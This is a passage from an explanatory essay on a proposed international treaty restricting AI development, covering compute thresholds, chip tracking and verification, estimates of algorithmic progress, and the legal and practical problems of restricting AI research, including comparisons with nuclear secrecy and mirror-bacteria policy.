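The agency could allow exceptions above 10^24 FLOP, under its supervision, for work such as safety tests, self-driving cars and medical technology. The drug-discovery model in the earlier example, at 2 × 10^24 FLOP, would need such an exception. Anyone who exceeded the limits without authorisation would be presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove intent.

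A limit on training compute needs a rule for counting operations, because chips can work with numbers of 32, 16 or 8 bits, and shorter numbers are faster but less precise. The draft counts every operation at least once, even if it uses numbers shorter than 16 bits. It counts operations on longer numbers as their 16-bit equivalent if that is higher. If 8-bit operations counted as half, a company could switch to them and report half as much compute for the same work.

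### Keeping track of the chips

The ban on large training runs would be hard to enforce if anyone could assemble many chips in secret, so the draft allows no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. At 40 percent of top speed, sixteen H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in about 18 days and 10^24 in about five years. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chips' speed, and 50 percent of top speed. On either set of assumptions, the owner of sixteen chips could break the reporting rule within three weeks but would need years to break the ban.

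Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or are connected at more than 25 gigabits a second, which is much faster than an ordinary internet line. A group also falls under the rules if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in sixteen H100s, so three standard eight-H100 servers in one building would be covered.

Each state would have 120 days to find all such groups of chips, move them into declared facilities and give the agency a register of their locations, types and, where possible, serial numbers. The state would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the agency certified its destruction. Owners would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, while a university with 40 chips might have to move them to a shared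 facility and use them remotely.

The 120-day deadline looks optimistic. Officials would have to find every qualifying group of chips in every start-up and physics department, and Scher and colleagues themselves expect trouble finding groups of fewer than 100. The first register would almost certainly have gaps, and delay would make them worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of AI restraint, assumes that the world's installed compute doubles every six months. At that rate, a register that misses 1 percent of chips would miss sixteen times as much compute if states compiled it two years later.

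New chips would be monitored from the factory until they are installed. Parties could normally buy chips from one another, but would need the consent of both the United States and China to buy chip-making equipment. The rule for equipment is stricter because a chip is useful for only a few years, whereas a state that acquired a factory and then left the treaty could go on making chips for much longer. States outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy either. The United States and China could also cap annual production to prevent stockpiling.

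### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted use of existing models. The draft lists several ways to do this: cameras, resident inspectors, measurements of power and network traffic, and devices in the chips. If none of these gives enough assurance, the draft requires the chips to be off.

In a scheme described by Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the operator of a data centre records every job, and inspectors check a sample by rerunning parts of it on computers that both sides trust. The operator then shows that too little chip time is left over for a forbidden run. The records must be nearly complete. At 40 percent of top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so to rule out a run of 10^24 FLOP, the operator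 would have to account for more than 99 percent of the chips' working time. For 100,000 chips, the figure is above 99.9 percent.

Limits on the connections between chips may be more practical. Chips used for training constantly exchange corrections to the weights, while chips that answer questions mostly receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves but a very slow link to everything else. Such a group could serve customers but contribute little to a bigger training run. It could still train a model by itself. By the arithmetic above, 128 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in a little over seven months, so the low threshold in the MIRI draft would require smaller groups or additional checks.

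A third option is to attach to each chip a tamper-resistant processor that could record what is in the chip's memory or control which other chips it works with. Scher and Thiergart think that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. They also concede that most of the methods they describe need years of research, so a treaty signed now would depend heavily on human inspectors.

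### The 2023 compute cap

The basic design is older than the MIRI draft. Miotti's proposed 2023 treaty also had two thresholds, a moratorium above 10^24 FLOP and a lower "danger threshold" at 10^21. Between the two, each state would regulate its own developers, for example by requiring outside audits and risk assessments. No foreign inspector would have to approve a run. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and promise to negotiate an international agency later.

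Miotti's ban was also broader because it covered possessing and using a model above the threshold, as well as developing one. That was more realistic in 2023, when far fewer such models existed, than it would be now that anyone can download some of them. His draft also defined FLOP as 32-bit operations. Developers train most large models mainly with numbers shorter than 32 bits, so a literal reading could have left much of the compute uncounted.

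Both drafts set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, although they are two years apart. If training methods became three times as efficient each year in between, a model trained at the limit in late 2025 could do what took about 9 × 10^24 FLOP in late 2023, so keeping the same number made the proposed limit about nine times looser.

### How fast a fixed limit weakens

The compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A cap would end that growth, but training methods would keep improving. If they cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 10^24 in about 4.2 years, because 3^4.2 is roughly 100. It would then be legal to build with approval. After another 4.2 years, it would take 10^22 and need no approval. *The Closing Window* (2026) extends this trend to the point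 where a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model and compute limits would no longer work.

How soon that might happen depends on how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls, and nobody knows that rate well. Most estimates come from published models. Researchers pick a level of performance, find the models that reached it, and measure how their training compute fell over time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows how badly this can go wrong with only two models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Extended over a year, that would be an improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times. Larger samples give more sensible results, but developers seldom disclose their compute, and Epoch AI found estimates with error bars that ran from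 1.1 to 300 times a year.

Epoch AI's best guess is about tenfold a year, including refinement after the main training run, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 50. In December 2025, a month after the MIRI draft used a rate of three, Scher published *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* with MIRI. His overall expectation for the next year was about 20, with an 80 percent range from 2 to 200. "Catch-up" progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an ability that some model already has. It is the relevant measure for a treaty meant to keep today's most powerful models from becoming cheap to copy.

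Other evidence points to slower progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate of 3.2 times a year, based on the falling price of running open models that reach a given score on a hard science test and adjusted for better hardware. Patel and Han trained small models with the methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found a combined improvement of only 1.57 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate about 2.1 times a year for 2012 to 2023.

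| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Evidence | Time from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 1.57 times | Experiments up to 10^19 FLOP | 10.2 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Small experiments, extrapolated | 6.2 years |
| Scher and colleagues | 3 times | Published models | 4.2 years |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | 3.2 times | Prices of open models | 3.9 years |
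| Epoch AI | 10 times | Judgement, including later refinement | 2 years |
| MIRI, December 2025 | 20 times | Judgement from published models | 1.5 years |

These figures measure somewhat different things, so their average would mean little. The low ones leave out most refinement after the main training run, while the high ones may include gains that smaller models get by learning from larger ones. A limit might last ten years, but negotiators would be wise to plan for two to four.

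### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues offer the best reason to hope that a cap would slow the progress that undermines it. They trained small language models with and without various improvements and compared the compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements helped modestly, and by about the same factor at every size tested. The big exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time, to transformers, the type behind today's language models. The transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy performance target and about 1/29 to reach a harder one.

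They then extrapolated to the typical compute of a notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At that size, the switch to transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain in efficiency, and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data adds another factor of 3.7. All the improvements they studied combine to a gain of about 3,360-fold, and these two make up 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale. For someone limited to 10^16 FLOP, the total gain may have been only about twentyfold. Progress may therefore come largely from a few ideas that help more as training runs get larger, rather than from a steady stream of new ones.

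Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. Researchers who cannot run large experiments may fail to notice a good idea because it looks unimpressive on a small network.

This is less reassuring for the MIRI draft than it sounds, because the 3,360-fold gain applies to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, barely above the level at which monitoring starts and far below the ban. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would leave nearly all the existing gains available and block only those that need larger runs, and nobody knows how many of these there are. The evidence is also thin at the relevant sizes. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, so the conclusions about large models are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude.

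A treaty limiting large training runs would also give thousands of talented researchers a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of small ones. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that progress has favoured large runs, but suggests that a long-term shortage of compute could lead people to develop such methods, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

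Much of the progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms. In Patel and Han's experiments, better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 over six years, compared with 3.7 for better models. They caution that small models probably benefit more from carefully chosen data than large ones do. Still, a list of approved training methods would miss a great deal if it ignored data. The MIRI draft's list covers data selection and generation, which now looks like a good decision.

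### Training spread over many sites

A state or company could try to avoid the chip limit by dividing a training run among many small groups of chips. Sixty groups of sixteen H100s would cost about $30 million at 2025 prices. If they worked together without losing speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in a month.

Developers who split a training run across several sites would lose some speed, perhaps a lot. In the simplest arrangement, each site holds a complete copy of the model and regularly sends its corrections to the others. A common training set-up needs about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site with 1,280 gigabytes can hold a model of at most 80 billion weights. One full set of corrections for that model is about 160 gigabytes, which takes over 20 minutes to send at one gigabit a second. Researchers have found ways to send corrections less often and to compress them, so the loss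 of speed is shrinking.

Under the MIRI draft, sixty groups of 16 chips working on one job would legally be a single group of 960 and would violate the treaty as soon as they were connected, but they would be hard to detect. Scher and Thiergart propose tracking chips instead of looking for data centres, because someone had to buy those 960 chips and nearly all chips come from a few suppliers. Scher and colleagues add that the agency could cut the permitted group from 16 chips to 8, and they would also restrict research on methods for training across separate groups. Chip tracking would work well for chips made after the treaty starts, but less well for the millions already sold, some of which were smuggled and have no sales records.

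### Gains after the main training run

A treaty that counted only pre-training compute would miss much of what makes recent models good. Epoch AI cites an estimate that training the first models to reason at length before answering improved their science and mathematics test results as much as ten times more pre-training compute would have. Other refinements have given gains equivalent to 5 to 30 times more compute. With a tenfold gain, a model pre-trained with just under 10^24 FLOP would perform like an older one pre-trained with just under 10^25.

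The MIRI draft deals with part of this problem by counting any process that changes a model's weights as training. Models that existed before the treaty have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training. Many of them originally took more than 10^24 FLOP to train, and governments cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded, but they can try to prevent large improvements. As worded, this limit applies to each run, so a company might carry out ten successive runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on the same model. The negotiators would need a rule for adding them up.

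Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation, and they normally leave the larger model's compute out of the total. DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities for about 3 percent of the compute. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, so developers would have plenty to distill from. Inspectors would see the training data for any run above 10^22 FLOP and could object to material from a more powerful model, but they would often struggle to identify it.

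Better prompts and longer reasoning can make a model more capable without further training, so no training threshold can cover them. Under the draft treaty, the agency would watch for such techniques and could lower its training limits in response. The lower limits would constrain future models but not existing ones.

### Is compute a good enough measure of danger?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist and then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, rejected the whole approach in her 2024 essay *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, that small models often outperform larger predecessors, and that nobody has shown that danger begins at any of the proposed thresholds. If governments use thresholds anyway, she would prefer that they update them as the field changes and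 also consider other measures of risk.

The evidence largely supports her view. In a comparison by Epoch AI, gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, does far better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3, from 2020, though both took about the same training compute. The link between training compute and ability is firmer over shorter periods and for some abilities. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best score developers could reach with a given amount of pre-training. Estimates from older models held up well for newer ones on four of six tests, but on mathematical reasoning the achievable score kept rising.

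Defenders of thresholds mostly accept that compute is a crude measure. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, also in 2024, recommended it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but that is unknown before training, so they use FLOP as a substitute.

This reply works better for a filter than for a ban, because a ban does more harm when it catches a safe model. Scher and colleagues accept this harm because they think setting the limit too high could be fatal. Someone who thinks the risk is much lower could agree with every factual claim in their paper and still find a limit of 10^24 far too strict.

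### Who would change the thresholds, and how fast?

Both drafts provide for changing the limits. Under Miotti's, the parties would meet at least once a year to review them, and the future agency would adjust them. If progress were threefold each year, an unchanged limit would become three times looser between annual meetings. If the parties met only every three years, the interval the MIRI draft sets for its general review conference, the limit would become 27 times looser.

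The MIRI draft therefore has a faster procedure for cases where delay would be dangerous. The agency's director-general can immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted size of chip groups or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lasts 30 days and then needs approval from the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China. This procedure suits sudden discoveries. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, about two years of ordinary progress. Evidence for smaller changes would come from the agency's tests of approved models, and Zhang and colleagues' method could help show when old limits no longer match current abilities.

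The veto is the weak point. Scher and colleagues regard it as protection against pressure to relax the limits, since both powers would have to agree. But either could also block a reduction, and a fixed limit becomes looser every year by itself, so in a deadlock the side that wanted more AI would get it by waiting. A safer treaty would lower the limit automatically each year unless both powers agreed to suspend the cuts. They would then have to settle on a rate in advance, which, judging by the table above, would take a long time.

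Even a yearly cut may be too slow if AI starts to speed up its own development. *Agreements Have a Clock* models progress from an AI that can automate programming to a much more capable one. Under its assumptions, and with no restraint, the first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half about three. If those assumptions hold, the most important part could happen between annual reviews.

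Lower thresholds also become harder to enforce. If training efficiency triples every year, the threshold for the ban would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in 4.2 years, and the threshold for monitoring from 10^22 to 10^20. A single H100 can perform 10^20 operations in about three days. The limit on how many chips can be kept together unmonitored would fall even sooner, from sixteen H100s to one in two and a half years. That would take 3.7 years at the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, and about 14 months at Epoch AI's tenfold rate. After that, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try, so their draft also restricts the research that would make such monitoring necessary.

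## Restricting the research itself

The MIRI draft needs to restrict research itself because a shortage of compute would not be enough to hold it back. Researchers have found many important methods with only a few chips.

### How much compute does a new method need?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training improvements used in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, Barnett found the paper that introduced it and added up the compute for every model in that paper, including models built only for comparison. About half of the improvements took less than roughly 10^21 FLOP. Where the papers described their hardware, about half needed no more than the equivalent of eight H100s.

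At 40 percent of top speed, eight H100s reach 10^21 FLOP in a little under four days. They would cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices. The same eight chips could repeat the published experiments behind some famous improvements in the following times:

| Improvement | What it does | FLOP in the original paper | Time on eight H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into pieces a model can process | 9 × 10^18 | 47 minutes |
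| Transformer | The type of network behind today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 3.5 hours |
| FlashAttention | Does the same calculation with less use of memory | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.3 days |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | Divide compute between model size and data | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1 year |
| Multi-token prediction | Trains a model to predict several tokens at once | 3.9 × 10^23 | 3.9 years |

Nine of the 36 improvements took almost no compute. Most of these were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, so testing them didn't require training a full model. Some needed many chips, but only for a short time. Work on ZeRO, a way of dividing a model's training among chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

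The compute limits in the MIRI draft would have blocked very little of this work. None of the 36 papers used as much as 10^24 FLOP in total, and 24 used less than 10^22, the level at which monitoring would begin. Of the 23 papers whose hardware Barnett could estimate, 15 used no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, the most that the draft would leave unmonitored. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

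These figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and the unpublished methods of closed laboratories, so the research took more compute than they show. On the other hand, the researchers had little reason to save compute, and people with fewer chips could have run the experiments for longer. The compute used to develop new methods has grown by about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the typical improvement in 2028 would take about 10^24 FLOP, and a cap would then stop much more research. But some of the growth may have happened because researchers now have larger clusters to use.

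The best counter-evidence is that small experiments can mislead. Scher cites Google researchers Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, who report that many ideas work well in small tests and poorly in large ones. A 2020 OpenAI study led by Jared Kaplan overestimated how much extra compute should go to bigger models rather than more data, partly because its own models were small. The Chinchilla study corrected the mistake two years later, using about 10^23 FLOP. Gains measured separately also overlap. Gundlach and colleagues got a 21.7-fold efficiency gain when they tested several improvements separately and multiplied the results, but only a 7.9-fold gain when they tested them all together.

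The transformer is evidence both for and against the view that limiting compute would slow research. Its advantage grows with scale, so a small laboratory could not have known how valuable it would become. But it already did well enough to attract attention in experiments that eight H100s could repeat in an afternoon. A compute limit probably does more to stop researchers from confirming good ideas than from having them. A secret project with a few chips might find dozens of promising methods without knowing which would work at scale.

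### What the MIRI draft would restrict

Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers research that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. It lists four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its abilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the compute it needs
- methods for training a model outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute thresholds
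- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chips are on the list because more efficient ones use less electricity, which would make a secret data centre easier to hide. The article also covers approaches to AI other than machine learning, such as imitating the brain. Scher and colleagues worry that one of these might need so little compute that chip controls would be useless. Research for a specific application, such as drug discovery, climate modelling or a robot for one task, remains legal as long as it does not advance general abilities.

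A division of the treaty's agency would classify restricted research as either controlled or prohibited. Governments must monitor controlled research and open it to review. They must prevent prohibited research, and must not assist it or allow it to spread. The forbidden forms of help in the draft include funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. The list is long because a company in one country might hire a researcher in a second who operates chips in a third, and each government could otherwise say the real work was happening elsewhere.

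Each party would send a representative to the division, which could reinterpret or move the boundary of restricted research and the line between controlled and prohibited work. This flexibility is useful because nobody can list future discoveries, but it also means that a project could be legal when it starts and restricted a month later.

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency to explain the rules to researchers in neighbouring fields, impose penalties and receive reports of accidental discoveries. Such discoveries are likely, because someone trying to make a medical model cheaper to train could easily find a technique that works for every model. The draft asks for secure ways to report and contain a discovery like this, but the discoverer would still know the technique. Penalties must be severe enough to deter, and a footnote suggests that governments might explore treating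 the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

The number of people to watch could be manageable if progress in AI needs rare skills. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who estimated that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget to build a leading model. The number would be much larger if the next important idea could come from a student. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI.

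### Where the boundary would fall

The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has a broader version of *Article VIII*. This version restricts any improvement in the methods behind leading models that would make them more capable or make AI more efficient to develop, deploy or use. It also restricts all research into kinds of AI beyond machine learning, whether or not the work seems promising, and has no separate exemption for specific applications.

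The university group in the earlier example, which halved the compute needed for training, would have a good argument under the MIRI draft that a factor of two is not "dramatic". The book's version plainly restricts the group's paper. It also restricts an engineer's method for answering customers' questions with 5 percent less electricity, because the method makes AI more efficient to use. The broader wording is easier to apply because reviewers don't have to decide how large an improvement is, but it covers much of what computer scientists do every day.

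MIRI's own commentary leans towards the broader reading. It says the prohibition would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train or more capable, even though the article itself requires a significant or dramatic effect. One reason for this is that small improvements add up. Seven improvements that each cut compute by 15 percent would together cut it by about two-thirds, which is a typical year's progress under the draft's assumptions, yet none of them would look dramatic alone.

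The drafters acknowledged in an online discussion that they lack good answers on the details of Article VIII. Scher also leaves open what a treaty should restrict and asks only how governments could verify the restriction. Readers of the draft have suggested more precise tests. One would require a developer to declare a narrow task, such as predicting how proteins interact, and general text prediction would not qualify. Another would ban any system that would still work if others copied it into a different field.

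Neither test would have flagged the transformer, the most important case, in time. It began as a system for machine translation, so a reviewer in 2017 would have seen a specific application with obvious benefits. Researchers learned how well it worked elsewhere only by trying it. A copying test might have flagged it then, but the paper was already public. A reviewer strict enough to stop it in 2017 would also have had to stop a great deal of research that led nowhere.

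### Money and jobs

Governments could start by attaching conditions to research grants. These conditions need no police, and a researcher who breaks one loses a grant rather than going to prison. They can also work quickly. In 1975, biologists at the Asilomar conference agreed on voluntary rules for recombinant DNA research, which ruled out some experiments altogether, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs or DNA that contained toxin genes. The following year, the US National Institutes of Health made a version of the rules a condition of its grants. Most of the laboratories doing this work depended on public money, so they had a strong reason to comply.

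AI research depends far less on grants than recombinant DNA research did. By Barnett's classification, 29 of the 36 improvements came from industry and seven from universities, so a condition on public grants could have reached at most seven of them. The Asilomar rules were also easier to apply because a biologist knows which organism her DNA comes from before she starts, whereas an AI researcher often learns what a method can do only at the end.

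Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills. The International Science and Technology Center, which opened in 1994, gave them peaceful work and contact with colleagues abroad. The United States had offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists under a 1992 law. A similar program for AI might move researchers into medical AI or treaty verification. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion a year, which the United States and China could easily afford.

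The AI researchers would have better alternatives than the Soviet scientists, many of whom had gone months without pay. Some could earn far more in a secret project, and others would continue because they believe in the work. Still, the programme for Soviet scientists did not need to win over everyone to be useful. Scher and colleagues see such payments as a complement to penalties, since the treaty would put many researchers out of a job.

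### Review and secrecy

Researchers in sensitive fields could submit their plans for approval before starting, as hospitals already do for experiments on people and drug companies do for clinical trials. Scher thinks software could make the review of AI plans much faster. Review would mainly prevent accidental violations, and if an honest researcher's approved plan still broke the rules, the mistake would be the reviewer's. A researcher who skipped review could not claim to have misunderstood the rules. However, reviewers would have to predict where an idea might lead, which even its inventor may not know.

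Review before publication has the advantage that the result already exists, and although it cannot undo a discovery, it can stop it from spreading. The physicists who withheld nuclear results in 1940 may have achieved a lot this way. According to Mark and Scher, probably the most important unpublished paper reported that graphite would make a very good reactor moderator, the material that slows neutrons and keeps the reaction going. German scientists made their own measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. The secrecy worked partly because of this mistake, and no government can rely on its rivals making one.

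AI researchers would find such a review more disruptive than physicists did. Many share code publicly while still writing it, so a review before formal publication could come months too late. Scher accepts that researchers in high-risk fields would have to stop sharing code this way.

#### Secrets from birth

Classification goes further, because it makes disclosure a crime. American law has an unusually strong form of it for nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making them is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out without seeing a government document. Officials then decide what to release. An AI version of this "born secret" rule could cover any sufficiently large improvement in training methods.

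The "born secret" rule for nuclear information has had one serious test in court. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government asked a federal judge to block the article, and the judge agreed. About six months later a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case. No higher court ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

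The *Progressive* case is a discouraging precedent for restricting AI research. The judge was sympathetic and nobody doubted what a hydrogen bomb could do, yet the government kept the information out of print for only half a year, because other people could work it out too. Someone who knows how a hydrogen bomb works still needs plutonium, factories and engineers to build one, whereas a good training method is much closer to the finished product, at least for someone who has the chips.

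Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order a patent applicant not to publish, disclose or even use an invention that might harm national security. Officials have issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography alone. The law works because inventors choose to apply for patents. An AI company that keeps a training method as a trade secret never has to apply, so a similar law for AI would have to require companies to report their discoveries.

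Governments could also restrict research through export law. The United States treats telling a foreign citizen about a controlled technology as an export, even if both people are in the same office in California. If this "deemed export" rule covered training methods, American AI laboratories would need licences for many internal conversations, because they employ many foreign researchers. The rule would slow the spread of methods between countries but let Americans keep improving them, so rival countries might see it as an attempt to protect an American lead.

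### Mirror bacteria

Biologists are now trying to stop a dangerous technology before anyone has built it. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life almost always uses only one. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Human immune systems might not recognise it, and in December 2024 an international group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that it could cause "pervasive lethal infections". Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that one could be created in ten to 30 years.

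BBC Science Focus quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass as saying that "pretty much everyone" agrees that creating mirror life is a very bad idea. *Reconsidering “Mirror Life”* reports that the scientists who issued the warning recommended against permitting or funding research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* adds that mirror life's lack of practical benefit strengthens the case for acting early.

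The dispute is about the earlier steps toward a mirror bacterium. Mirror-image molecules are useful in themselves, for instance as possible drugs, but making them also brings the bacterium closer. In *Building Decision Points Into Research’s Slipperiest Slopes*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, John Evans, Craig Callender and three colleagues describe two options. A ban could allow all research until making the bacterium is almost trivial, or it could forbid anything that might someday contribute, which could stifle much of biochemistry. They want a "clear, practicable line" between the two.

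Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules, thinks a broad moratorium on early research would be premature. According to *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Zhu considers mirror organisms far beyond what science can do today. *Mirror Life* (2025) notes that scientists met in Manchester and at the US National Academies in September 2025 to discuss where to set red lines. More than a year later, Glickstein still describes the policy discussions as "emerging".

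Negotiators of an AI treaty should find this worrying, because research on mirror bacteria is easier to restrict than AI research. Nobody makes money from mirror bacteria, no government is known to want them, and the steps towards them are physical. A mirror-image ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, either exists or does not. Better AI training methods, by contrast, earn money immediately, and superintelligence has powerful supporters.

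The biologists' discussion suggests a useful alternative to drawing a single line. Evans and colleagues prefer a series of points at which researchers must decide whether to go on, and slides on the National Academies site suggest that such a framework could help with other dangerous technologies. For AI, a natural point is the move from small experiments to large ones. Researchers could try new methods freely on a few chips but would need permission to test them at scale, where most ideas fail and violations are easier to see. The MIRI draft's list of approved methods for medium-sized runs already works somewhat like this, but the draft would also prohibit some small experiments.

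### Free speech

The constitutional problem is largely American, but it affects every party, because a treaty without the United States would not cover most of the leading companies. Mark and Scher consider two ways of restricting AI. One is to forbid the publication of a research result in advance, which requires the government to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm. The Supreme Court used this test in 1971, when it refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. The government could seldom meet the test for a paper on training methods, because the harm would depend on someone else using the method, acquiring enough chips and building a model that proved dangerous.

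The government would have a better chance if it licensed activities instead. Courts can accept a licensing system that affects speech if its standards are clear, decisions are quick, applicants can go to court and the government has to justify each refusal. Mark and Scher also point to *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that the groups were about to attack the United States. A court might therefore accept a serious future danger from AI as a reason for regulation.

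*Holder* offers only limited support for Article VIII, however. It concerned help for named foreign organisations, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid teaching a prohibited method to anyone. Daniel Bernstein's case is closer. He wrote an encryption program in the 1990s and needed a government licence to publish it. A federal court agreed that the code was a form of speech, because researchers use code to explain ideas to one another. That ruling does not bind other courts, and later judges have often upheld rules aimed at what software does. Companies may also get less protection than academics. MIRI itself calls the analysis, since retitled *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a starting point.

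TechFreedom, a US think tank that often opposes technology regulation, expects the courts to be stricter. It argues that most current proposals to restrict the output of AI models regulate speech based on its content and would fail the courts' most demanding test. Its argument is about model output, but a ban on papers about better training methods would also regulate speech based on its content.

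Publications and lectures are the easiest parts of research to find, but these rules make them the hardest for an American government to ban. Experiments are easier to ban, but Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of eight H100s. If the government prosecutes someone, a public trial may reveal more of the secret. A Chinese negotiator could also reasonably ask what would happen if an American court struck down the law that put the treaty into effect. The negotiators could reduce this risk by leaving publication out of the first version and restricting experiments, funding and the use of new methods in larger training runs.

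### Safety research, repression and mistakes

A ban could also hold back the research that would make AI safe. Scher and colleagues would lift their restrictions only after alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had a record of success over several years. If the rules deterred researchers from that work, the ban would last longer. Safety research is hard to separate from research that makes AI more capable. Partly for safety, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The method also helped turn raw language models into products like ChatGPT. Under Article VIII, a reviewer might well have called it a significant advance in general abilities.

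Defenders of the ban can reply that much safety work needs no better models. Researchers could still test existing ones, study how they work internally and retrain them within limits, and the agency could treat sensitive projects as controlled instead of prohibited. That seems right for much of the field. But some companies plan to have more capable AI do most of the alignment research, which they hope will work, and the ban would rule that out. Scher and colleagues regard this plan as an irresponsible gamble, because the AI would need to be trustworthy before anyone knew how to make it so. People who think the plan is the best hope will see the ban as dangerous in itself.

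Repression is a more general danger. The treaty would require governments to track certain scientists, question them and punish them for work that the authorities consider too advanced. A government that already jails its critics could accuse an inconvenient researcher of doing restricted work, and outsiders could not easily check the charge because the evidence would be secret. Scher warns of political repression, excessive surveillance and harm from well-meaning officials who write the rules badly.

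Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This comparison is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely and fairly close. The surveillance would begin when the treaty took effect, while the danger it is meant to prevent might be decades away or never arrive. Scher and colleagues also suggest narrow powers, international control and openness about how governments use those powers, but openness is difficult to combine with secret research.

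Even honest reviewers would make many mistakes. Suppose researchers submit 20,000 papers a year, 1,000 of them contain restricted methods, and reviewers judge 90 percent of each kind correctly. The reviewers would stop 900 restricted papers and miss 100. They would also stop 1,900 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of the papers they stopped would be harmless. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever restricted work is rare. A stricter standard would let fewer dangerous papers through but stop more harmless ones. The agency can release a harmless paper later, but it cannot recall a dangerous one. The MIRI draft lets researchers ask for the boundary to be clarified or moved, but Article VIII gives them no independent appeal.

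### Would a leaky ban be worth having?

Rules would not stop all the research, but they might not need to. Scher guesses that criminal penalties, social stigma and the loss of investment would cut the effort going into leading AI research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. Scher admits the figure is speculative, and it depends on whether people believe the rules will be enforced.

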